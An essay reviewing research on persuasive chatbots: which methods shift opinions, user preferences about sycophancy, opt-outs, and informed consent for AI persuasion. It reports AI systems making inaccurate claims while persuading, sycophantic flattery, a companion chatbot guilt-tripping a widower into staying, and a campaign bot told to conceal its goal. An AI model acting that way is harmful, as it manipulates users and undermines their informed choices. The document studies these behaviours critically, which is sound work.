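The largest study of how AI persuades suggests that a user who bans emotional appeals and allows facts, because she thinks facts are the weaker influence, is allowing the stronger one. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with an AI given one of eight instructions. An AI told simply to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinions by 8.3 percentage points, and one told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6. Two methods from research on human persuasion did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's own values, and deep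 canvassing, which draws out personal experience.

Across the eight instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. In later experiments with expert persuaders by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI likewise lost its advantage when it had to write as briefly and slowly as a person. Tailoring arguments to personal details, which many people fear, added only about 0.4 points on average and never more than one point.

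An AI that is allowed to persuade people with "facts" may also make many false claims. When Hackenburg, Tappin and their co-authors told one version of GPT-4o to persuade with information, fact-checking rated 62% of its claims as accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors did not seem to explain its persuasiveness. Telling another model to invent evidence made its claims less accurate but did not make it more convincing. A user who wants facts therefore needs a separate rule about truth, such as the truthfulness instruction that Costello and colleagues tested.

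In their petition experiments, however, Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between how much a method changed attitudes and how much it increased signing. Information was the weakest strategy for getting signatures but had a clear advantage in changing attitudes. After the combined strategy, the most effective ways to get signatures were helping people plan when and how they would act, which raised signing by 21.2 percentage points, and leading them from small commitments to larger ones, which raised it by 20.6. Neither needs an emotional appeal, and a user could easily mistake the first for practical help.

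Practical help can be persuasive, even though most people would call it good service. In UBC's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), a researcher describes experiments in which GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two from a human persuader. GPT-4 also offered more concrete support, such as vegan brands to buy, and agreed with people more often. People found its conversations more pleasant.

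Participants in the petition experiments had some idea of what the chatbot was doing. After the conversation, they rated how strongly they had experienced the effects that each strategy was meant to produce, such as emotion or a sense of having made a plan. They generally gave the highest rating to the effect that matched the strategy used on them. Across versions of the chatbot, how much they said they had learned closely tracked how much their attitudes changed, but not how much signing changed. People can therefore often tell what kind of conversation they have had, at least when asked soon afterwards, but it is harder for them to tell how much it changed what they did.

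None of these experiments asked people beforehand which method would most change their minds, so the claim that users fear the wrong things about chatbots is partly an inference from older research on lay beliefs, the common preference for figures over vivid images, and measurements of how strongly information persuades. The inference is reasonable, but a direct test would be much more convincing and easy to run. Researchers could ask people to rank stories, figures, flattery and practical help by their likely effect, then randomly assign each person to one.

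It also doesn't follow that the user should ban facts. If the chatbot tells her that shop takings rose in three cities with a driving charge, and this is true and typical, it has given her a good reason to change her mind. Facts are a problem only if they are false or selective, or if there are too many for her to check. Limiting the chatbot to two or three claims per reply, with sources and the strongest evidence on the other side, would address those problems more directly than banning emotion. But it would also make the chatbot slower and less informative, so she might reasonably decide against it.

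### Refusing a method without fearing it

A defender of user-set limits has a good reply to much of this evidence, which is that people can object to a method because it is disrespectful, whether or not it works. Someone whose friend lied to her may reasonably be angry even if she never believed the lie. Similarly, the user who calls the child's story a trick may mean that a chatbot should not use her sympathy to change her mind. That objection does not depend on how persuasive stories are, so an experiment on their effects cannot refute it.

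The reply also fits the idea that she has the last word over her own assistant. She may refuse stories without proving that they are dangerous, just as Enoch may refuse to give up the salt without proving that it is good for him. If designers overrode her refusal because stories had turned out to be weak, they would be relying on a fact she had not asked about.

It gives much less support to her permissions. People usually have a reason for refusing a method, but they often permit one because they see no reason to worry. If she allows unlimited figures because she thinks they cannot sway her, her permission depends on a belief that may be false. Her wish to be treated as a rational adult could justify the permission instead, but then she should be willing to keep it after learning how persuasive large numbers of figures can be.

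The reply also doesn't justify a refusal meant as protection. Many users will have both motives, and a setting that records only "no emotional appeals" can't distinguish them. Two more questions could: "Would you still refuse this if it hardly ever changed anyone's mind?" and "Would you still allow the other kinds of influence if they worked better?" If someone says yes to both, the evidence on persuasion doesn't affect their objection. If they say no to either, they need to see that evidence before anyone treats their answer as binding.

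However, people can object to disrespect only if they notice it. Those who mistook flattery for politeness, or sent a letter they had not asked for, might well have found the method insulting if somebody had explained it. Not objecting to it on a settings page is therefore weak evidence that they would accept it.

### Whether training or experience helps

Training can make people harder to persuade. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had participants role-play a language model in training by predicting the next word, copying model answers and choosing between replies to earn a reward. Some of the examples were about persuasion and manipulation. A control group watched a video on the history of AI. All 274 participants then met a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money from them for no good reason, or recommended hotels. The odds of being persuaded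 were 42% lower in the role-play group, although the data are also consistent with a reduction of only a few per cent.

Ideally, training would help people resist bad influence and stay open to good influence. Among people the chatbot persuaded, the trained group gave more to the charity than the control group (an average of $72 against $63) and less to the chatbot with no good cause ($43 against $61). This is only weak evidence that training had that effect, because the comparisons leave out everyone who refused to pay. Sagarin and colleagues found clearer evidence in their first experiment, where training made advertisements with fake experts less persuasive and those with real experts more persuasive.

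Ordinary experience seems to help less. Fan and colleagues found that neither experience with AI nor expertise in it predicted who would resist, and that people who reported more experience with persuasion were somewhat more likely to give in. Shi and colleagues found no clear link between how well people thought they understood AI and how many manipulative replies they recognised. So a user's confidence that she understands chatbots is a poor reason to trust the limits she sets more than anyone else's.

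Resisting persuasion is also a different skill from predicting it. A person could become more sceptical of everything a chatbot writes and still not know whether stories or figures affect her more. Neither Fan and colleagues nor Orchinik and Rand measured self-prediction. To find out whether training improves it, researchers would have to ask people how much each method would change their views, measure how much it did, and repeat both steps after the training.

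Sagarin's results suggest that feedback on a person's own case would work better than a general lesson. During set-up, a chatbot could let the user try a short conversation of each kind on a minor question, record her opinion before and after, and show her the changes. One conversation would be a noisy measure, since her opinion might change because of the subject or because she answered carelessly the first time. She would need several trials to learn much about herself, and these would give the company an equally good record of what changes her mind.

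## Do people choose the influence they say they want?

A user could know exactly which methods change her mind, ask for the ones she approves of, and still choose others. Asking for counterarguments is a good test of this, because it sounds open-minded but getting them can be unpleasant. Ticking "challenge my views" on a settings page takes no effort, but the user has to put up with the result later, when the chatbot interrupts her with an objection about bus fares while she is trying to finish the consultation form.

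### Giving up money to avoid the other side

*Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) pooled studies that let people choose between material supporting their views and material challenging them, and found a moderate preference for the supporting material.

In *Liberals and conservatives are similarly motivated to avoid exposure*, Frimer, Skitka and Motyl (2017) tested whether people would give up money to avoid reading opposing views. They entered 202 Americans in a prize draw for $10 and told them their next task was to read eight statements against their own position on same-sex marriage. Participants could read eight statements on their own side instead, but then their prize would be only $7. About 63% chose the smaller prize, as did 62% of 245 people in a repeat of the experiment. Supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage were about equally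 likely to do so.

Turning down the extra $3 cost participants less than it seems, because they had only a chance of winning it. They did not know their odds, but if all 202 were competing for a single prize, the extra $3 was worth about a cent and a half to each of them. The study also offered no neutral option, such as statements about gardening, so the result doesn't show which people were avoiding the other side and which simply enjoyed reading their own.

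A survey of 146 Canadians in the same paper suggests that preferring to hear from one's own side is different from wanting to avoid the other side. Compared with undecided voters, supporters of the left-wing New Democratic Party were more interested in hearing from their own side and less interested in hearing from Conservatives. Conservatives also preferred their own side but were no less interested than undecided voters in hearing from New Democrats.

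American voters were about as interested in hearing from supporters of an opposing candidate as in taking out the rubbish, but they preferred it to having a tooth pulled. Looking into the reasons, Frimer and colleagues found that people expected such a conversation to be tiring and frustrating, and to damage their relationship with the other person. A user who lets a chatbot disagree with her doesn't risk a friendship, so she may tolerate objections from it that she would avoid hearing from friends or family.

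People also expect hearing opposing views to feel worse than it does. *Selective Exposure Partly Relies on Faulty Affective Forecasts* (Dorison, Minson and Rogers, 2019) reports five studies with 2,455 people. Clinton voters overestimated how bad they would feel while watching Donald Trump's inaugural address and while reading statements by Trump voters. Democrats and Republicans made the same mistake about speeches by the other party's senators. They made these mistakes because they underestimated how much of the content they would agree with. When the researchers corrected these forecasts, people's tendency to choose their own side's views fell by 24–34%.

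Most of the tendency therefore survived the correction. Minson and Dorison review some possible reasons for it. Opposing views may threaten people's self-image, or take more effort than people want to spend. People may also assume that they already see the issue objectively, which is the explanation with the strongest evidence. A chatbot should respect some of these reasons more than others. Tiredness is a good reason for a user to skip an objection. But if she skips it because she is sure that the other side has nothing to teach her, she is showing the attitude that her request for counterarguments was probably meant to correct.

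The prize-draw experiment can't show that people act against their stated preferences, because nobody asked the participants beforehand whether they wanted to hear opposing views. Those who took the smaller prize may never have said they did.

### Which chatbots people prefer

People say they want the truth from AI. In an international survey by Coelho and Hale, cited in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), respondents mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. To find out how people would rate a chatbot that put accuracy first, Naveed and Fain instructed one version of GPT-5.4-mini to judge users' claims on their merits and to hold its position unless a user gave it a good reason to change. They told a second version to be gently sycophantic and a third to be strongly sycophantic, and gave a fourth no special instructions.

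| Version of the chatbot | Accepted the user's assumptions | Still correct after the user pushed back | Discussions that left people less confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 20% | 82% | 14% |
| No special instructions | 50% | 60% | 4% |
| Gently sycophantic | 59% | 45% | 7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 72% | 9% | 10% |

The first two columns come from standard test questions. The last comes from an experiment in which 200 Americans each discussed three policies, such as a four-day working week, with one version of the chatbot. The accuracy-first version scored 3.66 out of 5 for respect, while the strongly sycophantic one scored 4.47. People were less satisfied with the accuracy-first version than with the ordinary one (3.76 against 4.41) and trusted it less (3.73 against 4.26). Making the chatbot more sycophantic than the ordinary version did not reliably improve any of these ratings.

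Another 198 people used the chatbots for feedback on two emails they had written. Those who used the accuracy-first version added about 15 words to their drafts on average, compared with 7 to 9 words in the other groups. An AI grader found no clear difference in the quality of the final emails, so people who tolerated a more critical assistant gained little from it here.

Naveed and Fain changed the chatbot's tone along with its readiness to agree. They told the accuracy-first version to stay respectful, but it may still have sounded colder, and participants may have disliked its manner more than its disagreement. Participants still rated it above the middle of the scale. The experiment therefore gives some reason to think people enjoy a chatbot less when it challenges them, but little reason to think they find being challenged intolerable.

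Ratings only record what people say. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) let people choose. Each of their 1,510 American participants faced ten decisions from a set of 30, most with real money at stake, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, after a few minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or after a few minutes with a chatbot given an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning. On average, 62% of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised supported the person's leaning, and the extra instruction increased this to 77%.

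After each conversation, participants said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later task, knowing that the researchers would act on 1% of the answers. About 65% wanted the same one. Extra sycophancy reduced that share by 1.5 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and people found the more sycophantic chatbot very slightly less useful and less enjoyable. The model had a larger effect, with GPT-5.2 raising the share by 5.6 points compared with the older GPT-4o.

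The ordinary chatbot also drew people away from their first leaning, although it mostly took their side. The gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions narrowed by 0.22 standard deviations. The more sycophantic chatbot had no detectable effect. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected a sycophantic chatbot to widen the gap. One likely explanation is that people learned something from the 38% of considerations that went against them. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that a little validation may make such points easier to accept. If so, the user with the consultation form might do better with a chatbot that acknowledges what is right in her view before it objects, although she would have to watch for flattery.

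Choices about personal problems look quite different. In the last of five studies in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people each described a situation they wanted advice on. They then had short conversations with three unlabelled chatbots, one agreeing, one neutral and one challenging, and picked the one they would most like to continue with. The agreeing chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of people, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely than the others to say it had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often said its advice was the most objective.

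In the first of the five studies, 228 other people rated how much various kinds of support would matter to them in such a conversation. Those who imagined talking to someone close valued emotional support and validation much more than those who imagined talking to an AI, while practical information mattered about equally to both groups. People apparently don't go to a chatbot mainly to feel understood, but many like it when a chatbot makes them feel that way.

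Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Those in the AI groups had 12 conversations with an agreeing, neutral or challenging chatbot about situations in which they were doing something possibly unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. People with the agreeing chatbot felt more understood by it from the start, and this feeling grew over the three weeks. They became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with others. The effect is small, but the 500 people who made their choice after three short exchanges could not have discovered it.

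### Why the results differ

These experiments compared different amounts of agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with a more sycophantic one, and people slightly preferred the ordinary one. Ibrahim and colleagues made their neutral chatbot by having a model edit the validation out of each reply, because ordinary models already lean towards the user. Their participants were choosing between a lot of agreement and almost none. Naveed and Fain tested both more and less agreement than usual, and found that reducing agreement made people like the chatbot less, while increasing it made no improvement. These results are all consistent with most people wanting roughly as much agreement as chatbots already give them. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that developers may have tuned their models to that level.

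The subject of the conversation probably matters too. A person who can win $3 by answering correctly has a reason to want her mistakes pointed out, but she may mainly want sympathy after describing a quarrel with a friend. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment were keener to consult a chatbot on tasks with a correct answer than on moral ones. The driving charge raises both factual questions about traffic and questions of fairness that people take personally. A user may well want objections to her view of the charge but not to her account of the quarrel, and a single "challenge me" switch could not satisfy both preferences.

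None of the three experiments asked people what they wanted and later observed what the same people chose. Nearly half of the people who tried all three chatbots preferred the neutral or the challenging one, and these may be the same people who would have asked for it beforehand. A better test would ask people whether they want a chatbot that challenges them, then let them choose a chatbot a few days later without reminding them of their answer.

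### Disapproving but still willing to take part

People can also reject a form of influence but still be willing to experience it. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK. Each participant named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign that was contacting people to promote the opposing side. The campaign aimed either to inform people or to openly persuade them, and used either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot. The table gives the effects in points on seven-point scales.

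| | Acceptability | Threat to one's freedom | Wish to avoid campaigns in future | Willingness to take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading rather than informing, US | −0.50 | +0.87 | +0.42 | −0.18 |
| Persuading rather than informing, UK | −0.57 | +0.79 | +0.56 | −0.23 |
| AI rather than human, US | −0.58 | +0.19 | +0.38 | +0.02 |
| AI rather than human, UK | −0.55 | +0.27 | +0.50 | −0.03 |

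Persuasive intent and AI delivery each lowered the contact's acceptability rating by about half a point. But using an AI made no detectable difference to people's willingness to take part, and persuasive intent clearly reduced willingness only in the UK.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch think willingness may have been too low to fall much further, because people dislike talking to the other side about issues they care about. Average willingness was 3.58 in the US and 3.80 in the UK, below the midpoint of 4. But average acceptability was just as low and still fell by half a point, so a low starting point can't be the whole explanation.

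The two questions also measure different things. People who call AI outreach unacceptable are judging how campaigns should treat everybody; one statement participants rated was "This kind of outreach is not how campaigns should operate". When people say whether they would take part, they speak only for themselves, and they may be curious about the chatbot or confident that it won't change their minds. British participants who usually avoid political conversations reacted more favourably than others to the idea of talking to an AI instead of a person, perhaps because it would be less awkward. Any of these people could also think that campaigns shouldn't use chatbots without contradicting themselves. Disapproval is therefore better evidence of the rules people would want for everyone than willingness to take part, which is more useful for predicting the settings they would want for themselves.

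Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out that a campaign would miss the disapproval if it counted only how many people talked to its chatbot. They also found that people objected to AI outreach even when it was only meant to inform, so a rule that lets campaign chatbots give facts but not arguments would not satisfy everyone who dislikes them.

Nobody in the experiment talked to a campaign, so it only compared one kind of answer with another. People who say they are willing to talk to one may not reply when the message arrives.

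### Refusing with notice

Field experiments can show what people do when they know persuasion is coming and can avoid it. In DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, fundraisers went door to door in the US. Some households had found a flyer on their doorknob giving the exact time of the visit. Others had a flyer with a "Do Not Disturb" box they could tick.

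DellaVigna and colleagues found that the flyer reduced the share of households that opened the door by 10 to 25%. The version with the box reduced giving by 30%, mostly in gifts under $10. They distinguish people who like to give from people who would rather not give but dislike saying no. The second group can end an awkward conversation by giving a few dollars, and the box let them avoid the conversation altogether.

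DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that refusing a fundraiser in person feels as bad as losing $3.80 when the charity is in the same state and $1.40 when it is elsewhere. They calculate that the visits left potential donors worse off on average. These estimates depend on a model of why people give, so they are less certain than the figures for opened doors and donations. The group with the box was also fairly small, with 1,070 households compared with 3,432 in the flyer group, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *The Impact of Social Pressure on Charitable Giving in the United States*.

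Choosing to give to a fundraiser at the door is poor evidence that someone wanted the visit. The same person may tick the box to decline a visit one day and give at the door the next, so anyone who wants to go by people's choices has to decide which choices to go by. An easy way to opt out also does not end persuasion, since about 70% of the giving remained when people had the box.

In a 2012 paper published by Oxford University Press, the researchers recommend letting households opt out. They expect similar results for other high-pressure methods, such as telephone appeals, but less so for letters. A chatbot falls somewhere between the two, because it replies at once, as a fundraiser does, but most users can close the window without embarrassment. The widower whose companion chatbot made him feel guilty about leaving is more like someone facing a fundraiser at the door, and a choice he made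 before the conversation would be better evidence of what he wanted than his continued payments.

Researchers make a similar distinction when they study home energy reports, which are letters that compare a household's energy use with its neighbours'. Evaluators usually count the reports as a success if people use less energy, but Behavioral Scientist points out that people may also end up with a dimmer house and a feeling of shame. *The Welfare Effects of Nudges* (Allcott and Kessler, 2016) therefore measured how much households valued continuing the reports after they had received a few. It used a price list, a series of choices between getting more reports and receiving various sums of money. At least one choice may be carried out, so people have no reason to exaggerate. A price list can also show that someone would give up money to stop the letters.

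The reports did more good than harm overall, but Allcott and Kessler found that the usual evaluation overstated their benefits by a factor of 3.7. Choosing more carefully which households received them would have doubled the benefits, which suggests the same letter was worth much more to some households than to others. A household that turns down its heating after a report has been influenced by it, but may still wish the letters would stop.

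A price list would also test the wish for counterarguments better than a single $3 difference in a prize draw. Researchers could let people try a chatbot with and without counterarguments for a week, then find out how much each person would give up to keep or remove them.

### Following the words or the choices

Suppose a user turns on "challenge my views" in January and by March has skipped every objection the chatbot has offered. The case for following her choices over her request is that she made them when her own time was at stake. Asking for counterarguments took little effort and makes a person look fair-minded, even if only to herself, and nobody asked her how much time she would spend on them. Her choices to skip also reflect how tired she is, what else interests her and how good the objections are. If the chatbot keeps offering objections, it may be following her idea of the person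 she would like to be rather than her actual preferences.

People can also make choices to impress others. Moore, Dorison and Minson found in *The contingent reputational benefits of selective exposure* that what people choose to read can improve their reputation in some circumstances. A user sharing her screen with colleagues might open every objection without reading any of them, just to look open-minded.

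Her request should count for more than her choices if she asked for counterarguments because she knew she would avoid them. In that case, skipping them is the weakness her request was meant to overcome, and if the chatbot dropped the setting, it would be acting on that weakness instead of her request. She would then resemble Frankfurt's unwilling addict. Her choices could also be mistaken, because people expect opposing views to be more unpleasant than they are, and a short trial can't show how months of agreement would affect her.

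This defence of her words can go too far. If every skipped objection counts as weakness of will, nothing she does could show that she has stopped wanting objections or never wanted them. Turning the setting off on a quiet Sunday, with no objection on the screen, would be good evidence that she doesn't want them, because she would be deciding about the influence itself. Skipping an objection late at night is weaker evidence, much as a gift at the door is weaker evidence than a ticked box. Whether she later regrets skipping it or is content with having done so also matters.

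The company's interests are another reason for caution. If users are more satisfied with a chatbot that agrees with them, the company benefits from treating every objection a user skips as a request for agreement. That interpretation may still be correct, but the company's interest in it is a good reason to require the company to ask users before it changes the setting.

The company can follow a refusal by holding back, but a request for objections is harder to follow. If she keeps skipping them, doing what she asked means continuing to press objections on her when she doesn't want them. A chatbot could offer one short objection and drop it at once if she skips it, while leaving the setting on. After ten skips, it could ask whether she wants shorter, gentler or less frequent objections, or none at all. The people who rated the accuracy-first chatbot poorly may have disliked only its tone,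 and she may have the same complaint.

A user might say she wants an AI system to keep raising objections as it does now, and then skip the next ten. Someone who trusts her choices more than her answer would say she asked for the objections because she likes to think of herself as a person who hears the other side. Someone who trusts her answer would reply that each objection takes only a few seconds to skip, and that she may read the eleventh.

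## When does agreeing to be influenced count as informed consent?

Suppose the user with the consultation form complains about the chatbot's objections, and the company replies that she agreed to them by ticking a box labelled "You may try to change my mind" when she set up the chatbot. Whether ticking the box counts as informed consent depends on what she knew at the time and how free she was to leave it blank. Medical ethicists have the most experience with both questions.

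In *Informed Consent*, Beauchamp and Faden (1995) distinguish two meanings of the term. The first is an *autonomous authorization*, in which someone who substantially understands a plan, and is not controlled by others, intentionally permits it. The second is an approval that satisfies an institution's rules, such as a signature on the correct form. A mature teenager can autonomously authorize treatment even if the law ignores her signature, and an adult can sign a valid form without understanding what it permits. A user who ticks a company's consent box has given approval under the company's rules. If the company wants to claim that it respected her, her tick must also be an autonomous authorization.

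### What the tick leaves out

Ethicists usually list five conditions for informed consent: competence, disclosure, understanding, voluntariness and the authorization itself.

Most adults are *competent* to decide whether a chatbot may argue with them. But people give permission once and then talk to the chatbot in many different states of mind. A person's competent decision doesn't show that the chatbot may start an argument with her when she is drunk or has just lost her mother.

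*Disclosure* covers what Beauchamp and Faden call material information, which is what a reasonable person needs to know to choose. For persuasion, this would include the subjects, the conclusion the chatbot is arguing for, who is paying, the methods, and how often people change their minds. The label on the box includes none of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, courts have judged doctors' disclosures by what the profession conventionally mentions, what a reasonable patient would find relevant, or what the particular patient would find relevant given her own aims. Chatbot companies have no disclosure convention worth deferring to. But a chatbot can easily apply the third standard by asking the user what she would like to know before she decides.

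*Understanding* is harder to achieve. A user who ticks the box because she thinks figures can't sway her has misunderstood what she is permitting, even if the company explained it clearly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also says that people can't comprehend some experiences in advance because those experiences change what they value. A year with a companion chatbot might be such an experience, though a conversation about traffic rarely is.

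A user's choice isn't *voluntary* if somebody threatens her. It is also doubtful that she consents voluntarily if her employer makes everyone use the chatbot and it won't start until she ticks the consent box. The request for permission can also be persuasive. In *AI's Ability to Manipulate Decision Making Requires a Moratorium on Its Use*, Bard (2023) calls for a US ban on using persuasive AI to recruit people for medical research until more is known about how to reduce the danger. The same worry is stronger when people are asked to permit persuasion itself. It is safer to ask them on a plain page that reads the same for everyone than in a conversation with the chatbot that would do the persuading.

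Finally, she has to *authorize* the influence, not just hear about it and carry on. Doctors have often missed this difference. In a 1982 survey that Beauchamp and Faden cite, only 26% of US physicians mentioned the patient giving permission or agreeing to treatment when they explained what informed consent meant to them. Most thought of it as giving patients information.

It would be unreasonable to demand all this before every attempt to persuade, such as recommending a restaurant. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that public health advertisements and nudges generally go ahead with little or no individual consent. It concludes that consent should be more robust when an intervention is riskier, more value-laden or more consequential, and when the person carrying it out has a conflict of interest and works unsupervised. By that standard, a chatbot needs very little consent to argue about films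 but much more to change votes for a paying campaign, because the question is contested, the campaign has a stake in the answer, and nobody else is monitoring the conversations.

### What people understand when they agree

Clinical trials are a good place to look for informed consent, because the law requires it and somebody usually sits down to explain the study. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies that tested what participants, or the parents of child participants, understood. The right-hand column of the table suggests a chatbot equivalent for each item.

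| What participants needed to understand | Share who did | Counterpart for a persuasive chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% | She can switch the setting off |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% | The chatbot works without the tick |
| The purpose of the study | 69.6% | What the chatbot is trying to make her think |
| Risks and side effects | 67.0% | She may come to believe something false |
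| Some people would get a placebo | 53.3% | Some of its friendliness may be a technique |
| Chance would decide who got which treatment | 52.1% | The company may test different arguments on different users |

Only 54.9% of participants could name at least one risk. Tam and colleagues found no improvement over 30 years, even as ethics committees and consent forms multiplied. Results varied widely between trials, and some researchers tested people years after they had agreed, so part of what looks like misunderstanding is forgetting. Forgetting matters for chatbots too, because consent given by ticking a box during set-up stays in force long afterwards.

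In *The reality of informed consent*, Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021) reviewed 14 studies that tested people's knowledge with questionnaires, and found even wider variation, with the share who understood randomisation ranging from 10% to 96%. In one Argentine study, 51.4% of patients rated their own knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14.3% scored high when tested, so asking patients whether they understood would have been a poor way to find out. In another study, one participant in ten thought their own doctor would mind if they dropped out, and the widower whose companion chatbot pleads with him to stay has much more reason to think the chatbot would mind if he left.

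People mostly don't read what they agree to online. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) invited 543 undergraduates to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. About 74% accepted its privacy policy without opening it. Those who did open it spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that should have taken about half an hour to read. About 98% missed clauses in the terms of service that allowed NameDrop to share their data with the US National Security Agency and take their first-born child as payment.

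Older people behaved much the same. In *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (2022), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 or over. Of these, 77.6% agreed to the privacy policy without opening it, and 83.4% accepted terms that required them to give up a kidney or another "redundant organ". Participants thought they were helping to evaluate a new site, so they may have been more careless than they would be with a real account. But the paper also cites a study that tracked the real browsing of more than 48,000 visitors to software companies' sites and found that fewer than 0.2% looked at the terms.

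Pew Research Center (2023) surveyed 5,101 US adults, and 67% said they understood little or nothing of what companies do with their personal data. Pew's *Key findings about Americans and data privacy* adds that nearly six in ten frequently skip privacy policies. Yet according to Levinson and Pozen's *Disconsents* (2026), US law has come to rely more on consent while doubts about its moral force and practicality have grown. A rule that made persuasion lawful whenever a user had ticked a box would continue that trend.

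The consent may still have been valid despite these figures. Some philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia hold that consent is valid if the person had a fair chance to understand, even if she didn't take it. Others think that without understanding she has authorized nothing. On the more lenient view, a trial participant who ignored an explanation given patiently may have given valid consent. That is much harder to say of someone who skipped 7,700 words that the company had no wish for her to read.

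A chatbot company could, with little effort, do better than either the trials or the notices by showing a user three sentences about the setting and then asking her two questions, such as "Who decides which side I argue for?" and "How do you stop me?" If she gets one wrong, the company can explain again and leave the setting off until she gets it right. She should not have to pass a test to refuse. In medicine, a patient's "no" normally stands even when it rests on a misunderstanding, and a user who refuses persuasion for a bad reason loses far less than a patient who refuses surgery.

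### When the wording decides the answer

Even a well-informed patient may agree to an operation when she hears its survival rate and refuse it when she hears its death rate. The philosopher Jason Hanna argues that such consent is invalid. He also suggests, more tentatively, that consent may have no moral force of its own. If he is right, asking users which influences they accept is largely pointless, because their answers also depend on wording.

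Chwang (2015), in *Consent's Been Framed*, agrees with Hanna about the patient but not about consent in general. He compares framing with ignorance. A man can validly buy a bicycle without knowing how dangerous cycling is, but he can't validly agree to surgery without knowing its main risks, because more is at stake and the doctor knows far more than he does. Chwang thinks framing invalidates consent wherever ignorance does, and that the remedy in both cases is to remove it.

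He rejects some easier remedies. Giving both descriptions may not work, because patients can cling to whichever comes first. A supposedly neutral pie chart is also a frame, and a patient might react differently if the colours were swapped. He argues that doctors should instead try to ensure the patient would make the same decision under every description, by explaining how framing works or by having her write down the advantages and disadvantages of each option. He cites a study in which a short questionnaire of this kind removed the framing effect in medical decisions.

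Others think Hanna and Chwang exaggerate the problem. In *Frames, Choice-Reversal, and Consent*, Gelinas replies to Hanna that a tendency to reverse one's choice does not by itself invalidate consent. Director (2024), in *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent*, gives the example of a salesman who truthfully says that 90% of his couches last more than five years. The customer might not have bought one if he had heard that 10% don't, but he still consented to the purchase. Director also doubts that debiasing works, and argues that a doctor who can't avoid framing a choice should frame it in the way that serves what the patient wants.

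The argument about doctors depends on their duty to act for the patient's good, and Director accepts that salespeople rarely have such a duty. A company asking users for permission to persuade them is usually more like a salesperson than a doctor. Director would still count a user's agreement as consent, but only by the standard that applies to a shopper agreeing to a purchase, which is a low standard for something that may change how she votes.

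Much of what looks like a framing effect on a settings page is due to missing information. "I'll help you see other sides" and "I'll argue for the side my sponsor prefers" describe different things, so a user can consistently accept one and refuse the other. A true framing effect would be a user responding differently to "one user in five changes her mind" and "four users in five keep theirs", which state the same fact. Software can easily check for this by using one wording at set-up and the other a week later. If the user agrees both times, her permission passes a simple version of Chwang's test. If her answers differ, the chatbot should not try to persuade her until she has settled on one.

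### Showing people the instructions

If the company does tell her what the chatbot is trying to do, that information may change the influence she is agreeing to. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested this in late July 2026 with 1,500 UK adults, who each discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued for it. Everyone learned that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. One group saw no label. A second saw a card, and then a permanent banner, explaining that they were talking to an AI. A third saw the same label plus the position the chatbot would argue for, a warning that it was meant to change their opinion, and the opening of its actual instructions, including an order not to reveal its goal.

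People who saw no label moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale. Those who saw the AI label moved 13.1 points, and those who saw the instructions moved only 6.3. Showing the instructions reduced the estimated shift on all 60 issues.

The AI label probably failed because it told people what they already knew. At least 98% of participants in every group correctly said afterwards that they had talked to a chatbot, and 29.5% of those who had seen no label wrongly remembered one. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had already tested labels on written messages in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They showed 1,601 Americans an argument for a policy and said that an AI model or a human expert had written it, or named no author. The arguments moved opinions by 9.74 points on average, and the label made no significant difference,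 although nearly everyone told that an AI was the author believed the label.

Those who saw the instructions argued back more in their heads and found the chatbot more manipulative, but they weren't noticeably angrier. They also didn't leave sooner, and wrote slightly more messages than the unlabelled group. But everyone had to complete two rounds of conversation, so the experiment can't show how many people would have refused to start.

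Participants read the card immediately before the conversation, and a reminder stayed on the screen throughout. A user who ticked a box in January and hears an argument in June, with no reminder, may be more like the participants who saw no label. The company would then have her informed consent on file, and the argument would still have its full persuasive effect on her because she had forgotten consenting. To avoid this, the company would need to repeat the disclosure whenever the persuasion begins.

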